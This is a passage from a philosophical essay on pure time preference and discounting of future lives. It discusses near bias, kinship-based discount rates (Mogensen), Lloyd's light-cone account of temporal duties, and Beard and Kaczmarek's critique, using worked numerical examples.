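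The philosopher Craig Callender defends the permissive view. According to Greene, Callender argues that pure time preferences don't exist, because ageing, the prospect of death and even the increase of entropy affect every real choice about timing. An argument against pure preferences would therefore have no bearing on how real people should choose. Greene replies that a preference can be partly arbitrary. Someone who takes the early cookie both because it is more certain and because it is sooner has a good reason and a bad one, and neutralists object only to the second.

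Even if Callender is right, a government can't use his conclusion to discount Nadia's life. Permissivists think people may accept less pleasure overall to have it sooner, but a person who does so both enjoys the early pleasure and gives up the later pleasure. If a government gives Nadia's sixties less weight than her twenties, she loses out because of a preference she may not share. Any near bias of her own would also favour 2130, her present, over 2026.

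Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a different reason to care less about one's own distant future. A woman of thirty usually shares more memories, desires and character traits with herself at thirty-one than with herself at eighty. Parfit argued that these psychological connections, rather than identity itself, make it rational to care about one's own future. The philosopher Jeff McMahan applies this to death. On his view, as Adler reports it, how bad a death is depends on how much good life the victim loses and how strong her psychological connections to her later self would have been. McMahan uses this to explain why the death of a 28-week-old fetus seems less bad than that of a teenager, although the fetus loses more years.

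Adler doubts that weak psychological connections make much difference to how well a life goes. A man who had a happy childhood but now feels little connection to the child he was can still recognise those years as his own. If a lack of psychological unity is bad for a life, a planner can simply include it when assessing how good that life is.

But if McMahan is right, and Nadia's connections to her later selves would have weakened by 1% a year, her fifty lost years count as 39.3. This discount starts at her death, so it would be the same whether she died in 2030 or 2530, and it gives no reason to favour earlier people over later ones. It also can't explain why a planner in 2026 should discount Nadia, because the two are different people with no psychological connections to lose. If this lack of connection were a reason to give Nadia less weight, it would apply equally to every stranger alive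 today, and it wouldn't grow by a fixed percentage each year.

### Time bias or social distance

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that people who care less about future generations are probably not responding to time. Near bias mainly concerns when one's own pleasures and pains occur. Experiments have found that it shrinks or disappears when people choose for someone else, or when the event isn't an experience. Choices about future generations never concern the chooser's own experiences, so near bias is unlikely to affect them. For example, a planner considering Nadia's toothache is considering someone else's experience, and her death isn't an experience.

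Near bias also seems to depend on how long a wait feels. Greene imagines someone who can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but who will spend the ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber and feel as if only seconds have passed. The early cookie loses much of its appeal, and it hardly matters whether the stasis lasts ten hours or forty. Nobody alive today will live through the whole wait until 2326, so impatience can't explain why anyone would give less weight to the people who live then.

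Greene suggests that people are responding to social distance instead. He calls this social bias, meaning that we care less about the welfare of people who seem less close to us. He returns to Cowen and Parfit's example, in which Cleopatra trades a stranger's life for a dessert. She might care very little about a commoner who dies in 2022, but she would presumably care no more about one who dies in 1522. She might even give up the dessert to save a future queen. A constant discount rate gives the commoner of 1522 far more weight than the one of 2022, and it discounts queens at the same rate as commoners.

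This explanation fits the long-range cases better than near bias does, but time still plays a part in it, since Greene accepts that living much later may be one of the things that make people seem socially distant. His argument is also partly about how people feel. A planner who learns that she has been discounting people because they are strangers, rather than because they live later, still has to decide whether she may do so. Greene thinks that social bias is at least easier to defend, because a relationship is a less arbitrary basis for concern than a date. But social bias supports a constant δ no better than partiality does, since people born in 2500 and in 2600 will be strangers to us to much the same degree.

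### Three ways to count a later death

A planner who decides to discount anyway has to choose whether to discount each moment according to when it occurs or each whole life according to its birth date. *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* (Cropper and Portney, 1990) offers a method that separates these choices. It first discounts the benefits of saving lives back to the beginning of each person's life, and then discounts from there to the present. Each step can have its own rate, ρ within a life and α between generations.

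With continuous compounding, Nadia's loss is

e^(−74α) × ∫ e^(−ρa) da, for a from 30 to 80

where 74 is the number of years from 2026 to her birth, a is her age, and the integral covers the fifty years that she misses. The table gives the result for each combination of 0% and 1%.

| Rule | Rate within a life (ρ) | Rate between generations (α) | Nadia's loss, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount each moment | 1% | 1% | 13.9 |
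| Discount by birth date | 0% | 1% | 23.9 |
| Discount only within the life | 1% | 0% | 29.1 |
| Do not discount | 0% | 0% | 50 |

When the two rates are equal, discounting in two steps gives the same result as discounting every moment directly from 2026. A model with a single δ therefore combines a judgement about Nadia's old age with one about her generation, and readers may not notice both.

Cropper and Portney also distinguish when a loss occurs from how large it is. Asbestos typically causes cancer only after twenty to forty years, but the US Environmental Protection Agency had valued a ban on asbestos products as if it would reduce people's immediate risk of death. In a calculation that Cropper and Portney cite, a man would pay only 70% as much at sixty as at forty to reduce an immediate risk of death, because he has fewer years to lose. Discounting at 5% over those twenty years lowers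 the figure to 26%. A planner who rejected the discount would still have to accept the fall to 70%.

Discounting each moment can favour an outcome that is worse for the only person it affects. Suppose a health programme could cure Nadia of either a condition that would spoil ten years of her life from the age of twenty or one that would spoil twelve years from the age of sixty. Discounted to her birth at 1% a year, the ten years count as 7.8 and the twelve as 6.2, so a planner would choose the ten. Nadia would have two fewer good years, and nobody else would gain. This violates what Adler calls Lifetime Strong Pareto, the principle that one outcome is better than another if it gives everyone at least as good a life and someone a better one. A defender could reply that a year at sixty is worth less to Nadia than a year at twenty, but would have to explain why, when she will enjoy it just as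 much.

Discounting by birth date avoids this problem, because every year of Nadia's life has the same weight. But it can assign different weights to people suffering at the same time. Suppose Nadia survives the accident with burns, and a man born in 2050 lies in the next bed with burns that hurt just as much. His pain counts about 1.65 times as much as hers, although they are in pain during the same hour. Among people alive today, someone born in 1966 also gets about 1.5 times as much weight as someone born in 2006, unless the planner gives everyone already alive a weight of 1. Near bias and psychological connection can't justify these differences, because both concern times within a single life. Supporters of the rule would have to appeal to something that changes from one generation to the next, such as kinship.

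Birth-date discounting also violates Adler's Lifetime Anonymity, the principle that it makes no difference which person has which life. A planner who doesn't discount satisfies both Anonymity and the Pareto principle. Someone who thinks we may favour our own generation will reject Anonymity, so it can't settle that argument. The Pareto principle is harder to reject because it requires no impartiality between people. It only forbids a planner from choosing what is worse for someone when nobody else benefits.

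### Discounting pain but not death

A planner could also adopt a mixed rule, discounting pain, which has a date, but counting harms to lifetime goodness in full. If this worked, a positive δ would reduce the weight of future suffering but not of future deaths.

The mixed rule fails if additivism is true and a life's goodness is only the sum of its experiences. Suppose an illness could cancel all the good in one year of Nadia's life, starting in 2130, or she could die a year earlier. Either way, she has one fewer good year. The rule counts the illness as about 0.35 of a year and the earlier death as a full year, so it gives the same loss of well-being two different weights. Now suppose a treatment would add one good year to the end of Nadia's life, but its side effects would cancel two good years from 2130. The rule counts the loss as 0.70 and the gain as 1, so it favors the treatment even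 though it makes her life worse.

To avoid this, someone who favours the rule needs an account on which a life's goodness depends on something other than a sum of experiences, such as what a person achieves or the story of her life. Velleman thinks that learning from a misfortune can redeem it, so that it no longer spoils the life as a whole, even though it was just as bad at the time. On such a view, pain harms someone in a different way from the end of her life's main project, and a planner could consistently treat the two differently.

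She would then struggle to compare them. Bradley worries that if injuries are bad because they make people worse off at particular times, and deaths because they make whole lives worse, it may be impossible to say whether a given injury is worse than a given death. Bramble responds that both are bad only when they lower someone's lifetime well-being, which avoids the problem. But the mixed rule would then have nothing to discount, because it counts a pain in full if the pain makes the whole life worse, and on Bramble's view no other pain is bad.

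Bramble accepts that consequence for mild pains. He thinks one more short, mild headache makes no difference to how well a life goes, so no number of people with such headaches is worse than one premature death. Broome argues that enough headaches would be worse, and that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Bramble's view is less attractive when the pain is severe. A night of agony that the patient has forgotten by morning may leave the rest of her life unchanged, but it still seems worth preventing.

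Even with a suitable account of lifetime goodness, defenders of the mixed rule need a reason to discount other people's pain. A planner can discount a pain because it has a date, but the date doesn't make the pain less bad. Near bias may explain why people discount their own pains, but it gives them no reason to discount Nadia's. Although the harm of a death has no date, a planner can still discount it by using the birth date of the person who dies.

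### Lives that never begin

Nadia can lose fifty years because she has already begun to live. But if a catastrophe kills everyone in 2050, she is never born, so the deprivation account can't count her among the victims. A catastrophe that instead left later generations in lasting misery would have victims among them. When Adler compares a longer life with a shorter one, he assumes that the same people exist in both outcomes. Assigning a lifetime well-being of zero to someone who never exists doesn't help if Bramble is right that removing everything good and bad leaves no level of well-being at all.

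This is the reasoning behind the person-affecting view, which counts the deaths in an extinction but not the missing lives. Bramble's starting definition of welfarism, under which something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody, has a similar consequence.

Replacement, a case associated with the economist Partha Dasgupta, shows why this view is attractive. In a simple version, either Nadia lives for fifty more good years after 2130, or she dies then and a new person lives those fifty good years instead. Total well-being is the same at every date in both outcomes. If a life that never begins were as great a loss as an equal number of years cut from an existing life, the two outcomes would be equally good. Most people would say that it is worse if Nadia dies, and that the new person's happiness doesn't make up for her death. Broome's flood example, in which people die younger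 and have more children, relies on the same reaction.

The impersonal reply is that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone. Its strongest support comes from Parfit's non-identity problem. Large public decisions affect who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so after enough generations, different decisions lead to entirely different populations. The government's choice between the hospital and the waste store would almost certainly have this effect within 300 years. If the government had sealed the store, none of the 10,000 people whom the leak kills would have existed, so a strict person-affecting view gives their deaths no weight, even with δ at zero. Supporters of the view can revise it to count the early deaths of whoever turns out to exist, but then they have to explain why sealing the store is better when it wouldn't give the leak's victims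 longer lives.

But the non-identity problem doesn't fully answer Replacement. It suggests that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, it doesn't matter much which people they are. It doesn't follow that adding a happy person makes an outcome better, or that the new person's years make up for Nadia's. Someone could accept that missing lives are a loss and still think a death is worse than the absence of an equal number of good years.

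Changing δ doesn't help with any of this. In Replacement, the two possible sets of fifty years fall on the same dates, so discounting each moment reduces both by the same amount. Discounting by birth date would favour Nadia's years by about a third, but only because she was born thirty years before her replacement, and that difference isn't what troubles people about the case.

The disagreement is just as sharp about lives that would begin very soon. If a couple could conceive a happy child next year but decide not to, her absence is no loss on a strict person-affecting view, even if δ is zero. A planner who discounts at 1% but counts missing lives would give her first years nearly full weight. If Nadia, whose life would begin about 75 years from now, is never born, the same planner discounts each moment of her eighty good years and counts them as about 26. At 5% they count as about half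 a year, but no finite rate reduces them to zero.

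## Discounting because later people are less closely related to us

A mother can put her own daughter first without thinking that other people's daughters matter less. A planner's formula could represent either her priorities or her view of how bad each death is. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) argues that philosophers' standard account of δ commits economists to a view they need not accept, that the planner's sum V measures how good each outcome is. Economists took the formula's mathematical form from Ramsey, but they can use it without his utilitarianism. V could instead represent how much concern one group of people, such as those alive today, should have for everyone their decision affects.

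Many objections to δ apply only to a ranking by goodness. The political philosopher Simon Caney, for example, argues that living later doesn't make a person less deserving or her needs less pressing, so it can't lower her moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status or that everyone should put her first.

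The objection about planners who later regret their choices is also weaker if V measures concern. A planner in 2026 and one in 2126 can then rank the same two rescues differently without contradicting each other, just as two mothers can each rescue their own child. If V measures goodness, at least one of the planners is wrong. And a planner whose concern falls with distance from her own generation needn't give people who died in 1348 more weight than the living, because her distant ancestors are as remote from her as her distant descendants.

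Someone who reads V this way still has to name a relationship that justifies the lower concern and show that the relationship weakens at a roughly steady rate. Kelleher concludes that pure time preference may be defensible in some circumstances, but he ends with an argument that, if sound, would rule out the way much of welfare economics uses it.

### From a parent's partiality to a discount rate

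The relationship that gets the most attention is family. Stern, who rejected any δ beyond his allowance for extinction, nevertheless wrote that partiality between generations was the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". Mogensen took the title of *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* from that remark, and he calls the view he defends discounting for kinship. The argument goes like this:

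1. Parents may, and perhaps must, give their own children's interests much more weight than strangers' interests. People without children may do the same for their nieces and nephews.
2. They may also favour their grandchildren, but less strongly, and this partiality weakens with each generation.
3. Our children make up the next generation, our grandchildren the one after that, and so on.
4. So people alive now may give each generation less weight than the one before it.

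Mogensen uses "kinship" to mean whatever it is about family relationships that justifies partiality, so the argument doesn't depend on how much genetic relatedness matters.

Suppose our concern halves with each generation and a generation lasts 30 years. Concern after t years is then 2^(−t/30), which falls by about 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% that Nordhaus has sometimes used for δ. After 300 years each person has a weight of 1/1,024, so the 10,000 deaths at the waste store count for about ten, and the government should buy the hospital equipment.

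### A world community without strangers

Step 3 is true of everyone alive today as a group, but not of any one person. The official who has to decide is unrelated to most of the people who will live near the waste store in 2326, and to most of the hospital's patients. She has no family reason to favour either group, so on this argument her discount rate is zero.

Mogensen raises this problem himself, using a choice that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg put to rich countries. They can cut emissions, which will mostly help people living in poor countries later, or pay for development in those countries now. Lomborg calculated that the money rich countries would spend complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could provide everyone in the developing world with basic health care, education, water and sanitation. Most citizens of rich countries are unrelated to either group of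 beneficiaries, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier one. There would also be no single δ, since each person would need one discount schedule for relatives and another for strangers.

Mogensen responds by changing who makes the decision. He thinks that for problems that need a coordinated global response, such as climate change, dangerous biotechnologies and risks from AI, the question is what "the world community now" should do. From its point of view, he argues, "there are no strangers", because everyone born in the future will descend from somebody alive today.

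He uses a rescue case to explain how a group can have reasons of partiality that none of its members has. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki, and Zoya, a stranger to all of them, are drowning. Neither woman can rescue anyone alone, but together they can rescue two of the three. Hiroko has no reason to prefer saving Kasei and Nikki to saving Kasei and Zoya, and Nadezhda has no reason to prefer saving Nikki and Kasei to saving Nikki and Zoya. Yet the two women together seem to have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki.

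The obvious explanation is that we add up the women's ties. Kasei and Nikki each have a mother among the rescuers, and Zoya has nobody. But if the world community adds up ties in the same way, the discount may disappear. A child has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. If concern halves with each generation, the four grandparents have as much concern in total as the two parents, and so do the eight great-grandparents. Someone born ten generations from now will have 1,024 places for today's generation in her family tree, although some people will fill several of them. The number of ties grows as fast as each tie weakens, so the halving that gives a discount rate of 2.3% a year along one family line gives a rate of zero for humanity as a whole.

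After this addition, a discount remains only if concern falls by more than half in each generation. If it fell to a third each generation, for example, total concern would fall by about 1.3% a year. Mogensen could also count only a future person's closest tie to anyone alive today, which does weaken with each generation. He leaves open how a group's reasons arise from those of its members, and notes that the members' reasons can't simply transfer to the group, because the world community isn't one of Kasei's parents. Without an account of how the group's reasons arise, kinship doesn't settle whether the collective discount rate is even positive.

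### Why the rate has to fall

Parfit accepted that kinship might justify some kind of discount, but he objected to a constant rate. Although he allowed that perhaps we should care more about our children than our grandchildren, he doubted that the fifth generation should concern us more than the sixth, or the fifteenth more than the sixteenth. His reason, which he gave later in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was that we ought to give some weight to complete strangers and ought not to give our own descendants less.

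So only the extra concern that relatives get shrinks over the generations. Suppose one of us counts for as much as 100 strangers, so 99 of the 100 units are extra, and the extra halves every 30 years. The table compares this with halving all of our concern every 30 years. Someone alive today has a weight of 1.

| Years from now | All concern halves | Only the extra halves | Yearly fall when only the extra halves |
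|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 91 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 1 in 104,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.002% |

The two rules give similar results for the first century. After 300 years they differ enough to change the government's decision. The 10,000 deaths now count for about 110, so sealing the store is slightly better than saving 100 patients.

Mogensen agrees that δ has to decline, and he uses Parfit's point to test how far. At a constant 1.5%, a descendant in 500 years has a weight of 1/1,710. We could accept that only if we also thought that one of us counts for more than 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive "clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500, apart from any allowance for the risk of extinction. At a constant 1.5%, it would drop below that limit after about 417 years.

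Mogensen keeps the limit set by this test even for the world community, which has no strangers to compare its descendants with. His reason, which he credits to the philosopher Alex Dietz, is that there could have been strangers, such as human beings discovered on other planets, and the accident that there are none shouldn't change how steeply we may discount our descendants.

A falling rate does make generations disagree, as Ramsey warned. When only the extra concern halves, people today would rather save 110 people in 330 years than 100 people in 300 years. People alive in 300 years, applying the same rule, will want to save the 100, who are their contemporaries. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, because a society three centuries from now will consist of entirely different people with different loyalties. They can disagree with us without either generation being inconsistent, just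 as one person can deny what another believes.

This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't help a government whose plan depends on its successors. If the seal on the waste store needs repairs every century, the officials who install it can foresee that later officials will have a reason to spend the repair money on their own contemporaries instead.

### Killing and failing to save

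Parfit also denied that a discount for kinship should apply to every kind of effect. He thought the US government may generally give priority to the welfare of its own citizens. But suppose it resumes atmospheric nuclear tests and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. Parfit found it plausible that special relationships make no difference here, so the government could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean by discounting the deaths of foreigners. He suggested that we might say the same about grave harms to our remote successors.

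Mogensen finds this hard to believe. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible. But if the one person is the bystander's own child, she has a much stronger reason not to divert it, and some philosophers think doing so would be wrong. Lloyd makes a similar point about friendship in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), though he defends a different view, on which nearness in time itself strengthens our duties. Most people would want more lives saved in return for killing a friend than for killing a stranger. Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that friendship makes even more difference to killing than to saving, but he leaves the question open.

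In these examples, we have a stronger reason not to kill people close to us. But a government that wants to discount deaths it will cause needs our reason not to kill strangers to be weaker when people close to us would benefit. Suppose a father has one dose of a medicine that could save either his daughter or two strangers. He may give it to his daughter. But if a stranger owns the only dose, he may not kill the stranger to get it. His love for his daughter adds to what he owes her but doesn't weaken his duty not to kill anyone else.

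Kinship might allow the government to buy the hospital equipment and let the later people die if the radioactive waste came from a natural deposit, but it is a much weaker excuse if the government produced the waste. Partiality does seem to matter when every option involves killing someone. A driver who must hit either her son or a stranger may surely spare her son. But it is much less clear that a government may steer fallout away from its own citizens and towards another country's, which is why Parfit's example is difficult for Mogensen.

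Mogensen also replies by appealing to the non-identity problem. On some accounts, a policy doesn't harm people who would not have existed without it. He argues that anyone who relies on a special duty not to inflict harm will therefore struggle to explain how it protects these people, though he doesn't claim that their suffering is unimportant. This argument may help a government that neglects people in 2326, but not one that risks a catastrophe next year, whose victims are already alive.

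The philosopher Duncan Purves used the same problem in 2016 to defend discounting in a different way, which Lloyd summarises. The later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to a policy. If their lives are worth living, that gives them a reason to be glad of it. Purves would therefore discount harms to people more the later they live. But this discount has to level off too, because the probability can't rise above 100%. It also doesn't apply to the lives that extinction prevents, since an act that causes extinction leaves no later people to be glad of it.

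### A permission or a requirement

Even if kinship justifies a positive δ, planners may be free not to use it. Mogensen says that we are permitted, but not required, to care more about our own welfare than about our descendants'. Parents often give up more than their children gain, and we don't think this is morally wrong. On this view, the present generation may give its children's welfare as much weight as its own, or more.

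Mogensen thinks morality requires some partiality when the choice is between nearer and more distant descendants. We would criticise a parent who gave her own child no more weight than a stranger, but not one who bought her child a cheaper present and gave the money she saved to children in extreme poverty. Common sense may permit a parent to give her child hundreds or thousands of times as much weight as a stranger, but it requires much less partiality than that.

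Kinship therefore mostly permits an official to set δ at 2.3% rather than requiring it, so a colleague who uses a lower rate need not be doing anything wrong. It is less clear whether officials may give up this permission on behalf of citizens who would rather keep it. A man needs nobody's consent to give up his own holiday for his descendants, but a finance minister who raises taxes for later generations is also spending other people's money.

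### Family distance and dates

Lloyd points out that if kinship justifies the discount, the date when people live is only a rough guide to how closely they are related to us. It is still a better guide than most. Parfit observed that our grandchildren can't all be born before all of our children, so family distance and time can't be completely independent. But they can diverge enough to show which of them matters.

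Suppose Greaves's Sarah is a frozen embryo. She has the same genetic parents whether doctors implant her in this century or the next. If only genetic kinship matters, her family has no reason to want her to live sooner. But a δ of 2.3% would make her life count for only a tenth as much if it began a century later.

The yearly rate also depends on how old people are when they have children. If concern halves with each generation, it falls by about 2.7% a year when generations last 25 years and by about 1.7% a year when they last 40. A society in which people became parents later would therefore have to lower its δ, even though nobody's death would have become better or worse.

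Kinship also does not weaken during a person's life. A granddaughter is as closely related to her grandparents at sixty as she was at twenty, so kinship supports discounting by birth date but not within a life. If concern halves every 30 years, Nadia, who will be born in 74 years, has a weight of about 0.18, so her fifty lost years count for about nine.

Other relationships might justify discounting better than family does. Mogensen considers the solidarity of people who share a moment in history, as soldiers who fought in the same war may feel close without having met, but he thinks any reasons this gives us must be very weak. According to Lloyd, the political philosopher Avner de-Shalit appeals to a moral community that extends across generations, to which people nearer to us in time usually belong more fully. This fits Greene's suggestion that people discount those who seem socially distant,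 and it may justify some of that discount. But a community doesn't weaken by a fixed percentage each year, since it may keep its language and institutions for centuries and then lose them in a decade.

### Kinship and extinction

If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2050, the dead would be people alive today, their children, and some of their grandchildren. Kinship gives us little reason to discount these deaths, and it may give us a reason to do more to prevent them, since many parents would sacrifice more for their children than for themselves.

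The lives that extinction would prevent are a harder case. A mother has a special reason to save her daughter rather than a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that she had a special reason to conceive her. Partiality is normally towards someone, and a person who never exists isn't anyone's descendant. People who count the missing lives usually do so because they think a world with more good lives is better, whoever those lives belong to. That kind of value is the same whoever assesses it, so family ties give no reason to reduce it.

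Many people plausibly want to have descendants, and so have a personal stake in humanity's survival. But this reason differs from a parent's partiality towards a child. A person who wants her family line to continue may care a great deal about whether it ends and much less about how many people would have belonged to it. Her wish therefore gives no basis for weighting each missing life, and so none for reducing those weights at a yearly rate.

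Even if the kinship discount applied to missing lives, Mogensen's limit would restrict how far it could reduce their weight. At a weight of 1/500 each, four trillion future lives count for as much as the eight billion people alive now. Mogensen recognizes that concern for a very large future population could dominate decisions about investment, but he doesn't take this as a reason to discount more steeply. He is open to the conclusion that people alive today owe very great sacrifices to future people.

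## Discounting because causes run only forward in time

Because causes run only forward in time, we can help people who will live in 2326 but not the victims of the Black Death. Some philosophers think this gives us a reason, unrelated to family, to care less about later people. Lloyd defends the boldest view of this kind, Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives. He measures nearness from the moment of choice to the moment of the harm, so the victim's date of birth is irrelevant. He also thinks we are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save fewer people sooner instead of more people later.

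### Two missiles

Lloyd's main example is Bunker. Betty will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. In five days the smaller missile will destroy Town One, which has 5,000 inhabitants. In seventy years the larger one will destroy Town Two, which will then have 6,000. She can deactivate only one missile. He reports that many of the people he has asked think she ought to stop the smaller one.

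Anyone who agrees gives a person in seventy years less than five-sixths of the weight of a person now. A constant δ of just over 0.26% a year is enough for that, but Stern's 0.1% is too low. Someone can therefore agree and still be appalled by the high rate in Parfit's radiation case. Bunker is evidence that δ isn't exactly zero, but it doesn't support a rate like 1.5%.

Neutralists usually blame such reactions on weak imagination, as Pigou did. Lloyd replies that this explanation works better for choices about one's own life, where people compare a vivid present self with a vague, elderly future self. Betty is comparing two towns full of strangers, and if we add that society will hardly change in seventy years, both are equally easy to picture. That is a good reply to Pigou, but the reactions could have another cause. Over seventy years somebody might evacuate Town Two or break into the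 bunker, and people who have agreed to ignore that possibility may still be influenced by it.

### What Betty shares with each town

Besides the reaction to Bunker, Lloyd appeals to a person's region of moral concern, which he defines as the part of spacetime that the laws of nature allow her to affect from where she is now. Nothing travels faster than light, so this region, which physicists call a future light cone, starts at a point and widens into the future. The Second World War is outside everyone's region today, so nobody can now have a duty to prevent it.

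Betty can affect almost the same things today as someone in Town One will be able to affect in five days. Someone in Town Two in seventy years will be too late to affect many things that both of them could have, such as a war forty years from now. Lloyd argues that Betty and the people of Town One therefore share a moral burden that neither shares with the people of Town Two. He thinks this relationship can strengthen duties, as friendship and shared nationality can. On this account, Betty has a weaker duty to prevent the later deaths, even if they are just as bad.

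Lloyd's account also answers Parfit's comparison with distance. If Betty can help someone, that person's region lies entirely inside hers, so the overlap is the other person's region. Two people who face death at the same moment have regions of the same size, wherever they are. The account therefore gives an official in Paris no excuse for neglecting people in London. The exception is a duty to someone whom the act never physically reaches, such as a duty to preserve an artist's work if its later destruction would make her life go worse. Even then, the discount for distance would be tiny. Lloyd calculates that being as far away as the Moon, which light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach, would matter less than a four-second delay in helping a neighbour.

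He admits that he doesn't know how to define the degree of overlap, because spacetime may have no end. The obvious definition, the amount of spacetime that two people's regions share, implies that what Betty ought to do this week depends on when the universe ends, which is surely false. In four dimensions, a region's size grows with the fourth power of the time remaining. If we assume that the strength of Betty's duty is proportional to the overlap, and ignore the expansion of space, then with 1,000 years left the overlap with Town Two would be about 25% smaller than the overlap with Town One, and Betty should stop the smaller missile. With 10,000 years left, the difference would be under 3%, and she should stop the larger one. With a billion years left, the difference would be less than one part in a million.

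A case from Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* creates another problem. In it, the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years, and nobody will notice. You seem to have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for "tomorrow" as you would without the freeze. If overlap is an amount of spacetime, the freeze reduces it, and Lloyd has to say that your duties to people who wake up afterwards are weaker. He could instead measure overlap by the events that two people can both influence. The freeze then makes no difference, because nothing happens during it. But then a delay matters only because of what happens during it, and time becomes a rough guide to something else, as it is for kinship.

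It is also unclear why Lloyd should compare Betty's region today with the victims' region at the date of the harm. Some people who are fifteen today will be eighty-five when the larger missile strikes in seventy years. They could spend decades facing the same wars and famines as everyone else now alive, yet Lloyd counts them as sharing less with Betty than people of the same age in Town One.

Finally, beings that can't have duties have no region of moral concern, so nearness in time adds nothing to what we owe them. Lloyd accepts this for what he calls mere moral patients, and says his view fits naturally with a theory that gives moral agents a higher status. If newborn babies are mere patients too, the date of a death affects how strongly we must prevent it when the victim is an adult but not when the victim is a baby, which is an odd result for a view about time.

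### A weight that stops falling

Like Mogensen, Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate, because over a long enough delay it would rank one life today above a billion future lives. He also argues that the weight given to future lives should have a floor, because nearness in time creates a special obligation that shrinks towards nothing as the delay grows, while the general duty to save people remains.

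Riedener objects that discounts based on relationships are too small to matter much, because they never reduce our concern for far-future people below what we owe an unrelated person today, which is considerable. He lists Lloyd among those who justify discounting by relationships, but the objection doesn't fit Lloyd well. Betty's overlapping region connects her to every adult now alive, including strangers, so her duty to someone in the far future can fall below her duty to any of them.

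The drawback is that Lloyd has nothing to compare the floor with. Mogensen could ask how many strangers one relative is worth. But every stranger anyone has met was a contemporary, so our sense of what we owe strangers would already include whatever nearness adds, and we have no experience of the general duty on its own.

A weight that levels off also makes Betty's duties change in ways she can foresee. Suppose nearness accounts for half the weight of a life saved today, and that this part halves every twenty years. In the original case, she should stop the smaller missile. Suppose instead that both launches are postponed by sixty years, to 60 and 130 years from now. The 5,000 people then count for about 2,810 and the 6,000 for about 3,030, so today she should stop the larger missile. If she is still alive in sixty years, she should stop the smaller one. She therefore has some reason to disable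 the controls now to prevent herself from stopping the smaller missile later, even though that will then be her duty.

Mogensen could defend such reversals between societies centuries apart, but Betty is one person, so Lloyd needs another defence. He imagines he has inherited money for a charitable foundation and is married to an archaeologist. An oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He now has a reason to write a charter that permanently commits the money to a museum of ancient Mesopotamia, because he knows he will later have a stronger duty to support his second wife's research. A promise to his first wife might also commit the money.

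The example does show that a good person's duties can change predictably, and that she can have a reason to tie her own hands. But in the marriage case, the man's duties change because one wife dies and he marries another. In Bunker, the only change is that the two towns get closer in time, and Lloyd set out to prove that this alone can change a duty. His reply removes the charge of incoherence but gives neutralists no new reason to agree with him.

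### Killing people later

The same view applies to harming later people. Lloyd says most people who share his intuitions think it is easier to justify causing a harm in the distant future than causing one soon. A Robust Temporalist would therefore be more favourable to a plan that raised greenhouse gas emissions to relieve hunger today.

Some of the people Lloyd has spoken to go further. If n is the smallest number of people whose rescue would justify killing one stranger today, they would accept an act that kills one stranger in fifty years to save n − 1 others at the same date. The victim and the beneficiaries are equally far away, so the lower threshold suggests that the duty not to kill fades faster than the duty to save. If so, a government that filled the waste store itself would lose much of the additional reason this gives it to seal the store.

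Lloyd leaves open whether the two duties fade at different rates. There is little evidence, since few people could say what n is even for killings today, let alone whether it falls by one over fifty years.

### A divorced couple and a nation of slave owners

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2024) admire Lloyd's idea but doubt that overlap is what matters. They ask why duties should depend on the burdens people could share rather than those they actually share.

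Beard and Kaczmarek's case Bad Breakup raises a problem for counting actual burdens. George and Jane divorced long ago and renounced any duties to each other, but both still have duties to their children, their children's dog and the maid. Jane and their daughter Judy are in a burning building, and George can save only one. He shares more duties with Jane than with Judy, so if shared duties strengthen what we owe people, he might have to save Jane. Beard and Kaczmarek call this preposterous. They add in a footnote that Lloyd told them this sort of case was one of his reasons for choosing possible burdens. Counting possible burdens does solve the problem, because Jane and Judy are in the same place at the same time, so their regions are equal and George's duty as a father decides the matter.

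Their other case, Slave Owners, concerns possible burdens. People alive today could have owned slaves. If they had, they would owe those slaves reparations, and later generations could not share that duty because they can't affect the present. Beard and Kaczmarek think it absurd that we should owe each other more merely because we could have committed this crime together, perhaps so much more that it would outweigh what we would owe the slaves' descendants.

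Lloyd does not appear to have answered this in print. He could say that reparation is a separate duty, much stronger than anything nearness adds, so the descendants would still come first. That reply would leave a lesser worry, that two strangers who could both affect the year 2050 but never act together have very little in common.

Beard and Kaczmarek would limit the idea to burdens that people share by working together. These include the burdens of projects so large that they need several generations, which they call Burkean after Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. This is a more believable basis for special duties, but it doesn't always favour the present. An official who seals the waste store today would share a project with an engineer who repairs the seal in 2126, but might share none with the hospital's patients.

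### Who can help whom

For their own argument, Beard and Kaczmarek add a person's region of moral dependency, the part of spacetime that determines how things are for her now. Anyone who could have helped her is in it. Since causes run only forward, later people have smaller regions of concern and larger regions of dependency. Beard and Kaczmarek propose the principle that people with larger regions of concern and smaller regions of dependency have less reason to care about people for whom the reverse is true. Like Kelleher, they treat δ as a measure of concern, not value.

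They think four familiar reasons for discounting reduce to this principle.

| Reason to care less about later people | Explanation in terms of regions |
|---|---|
| Later people will be better off | Earlier people can use more of spacetime to help others, and later people enjoy the results |
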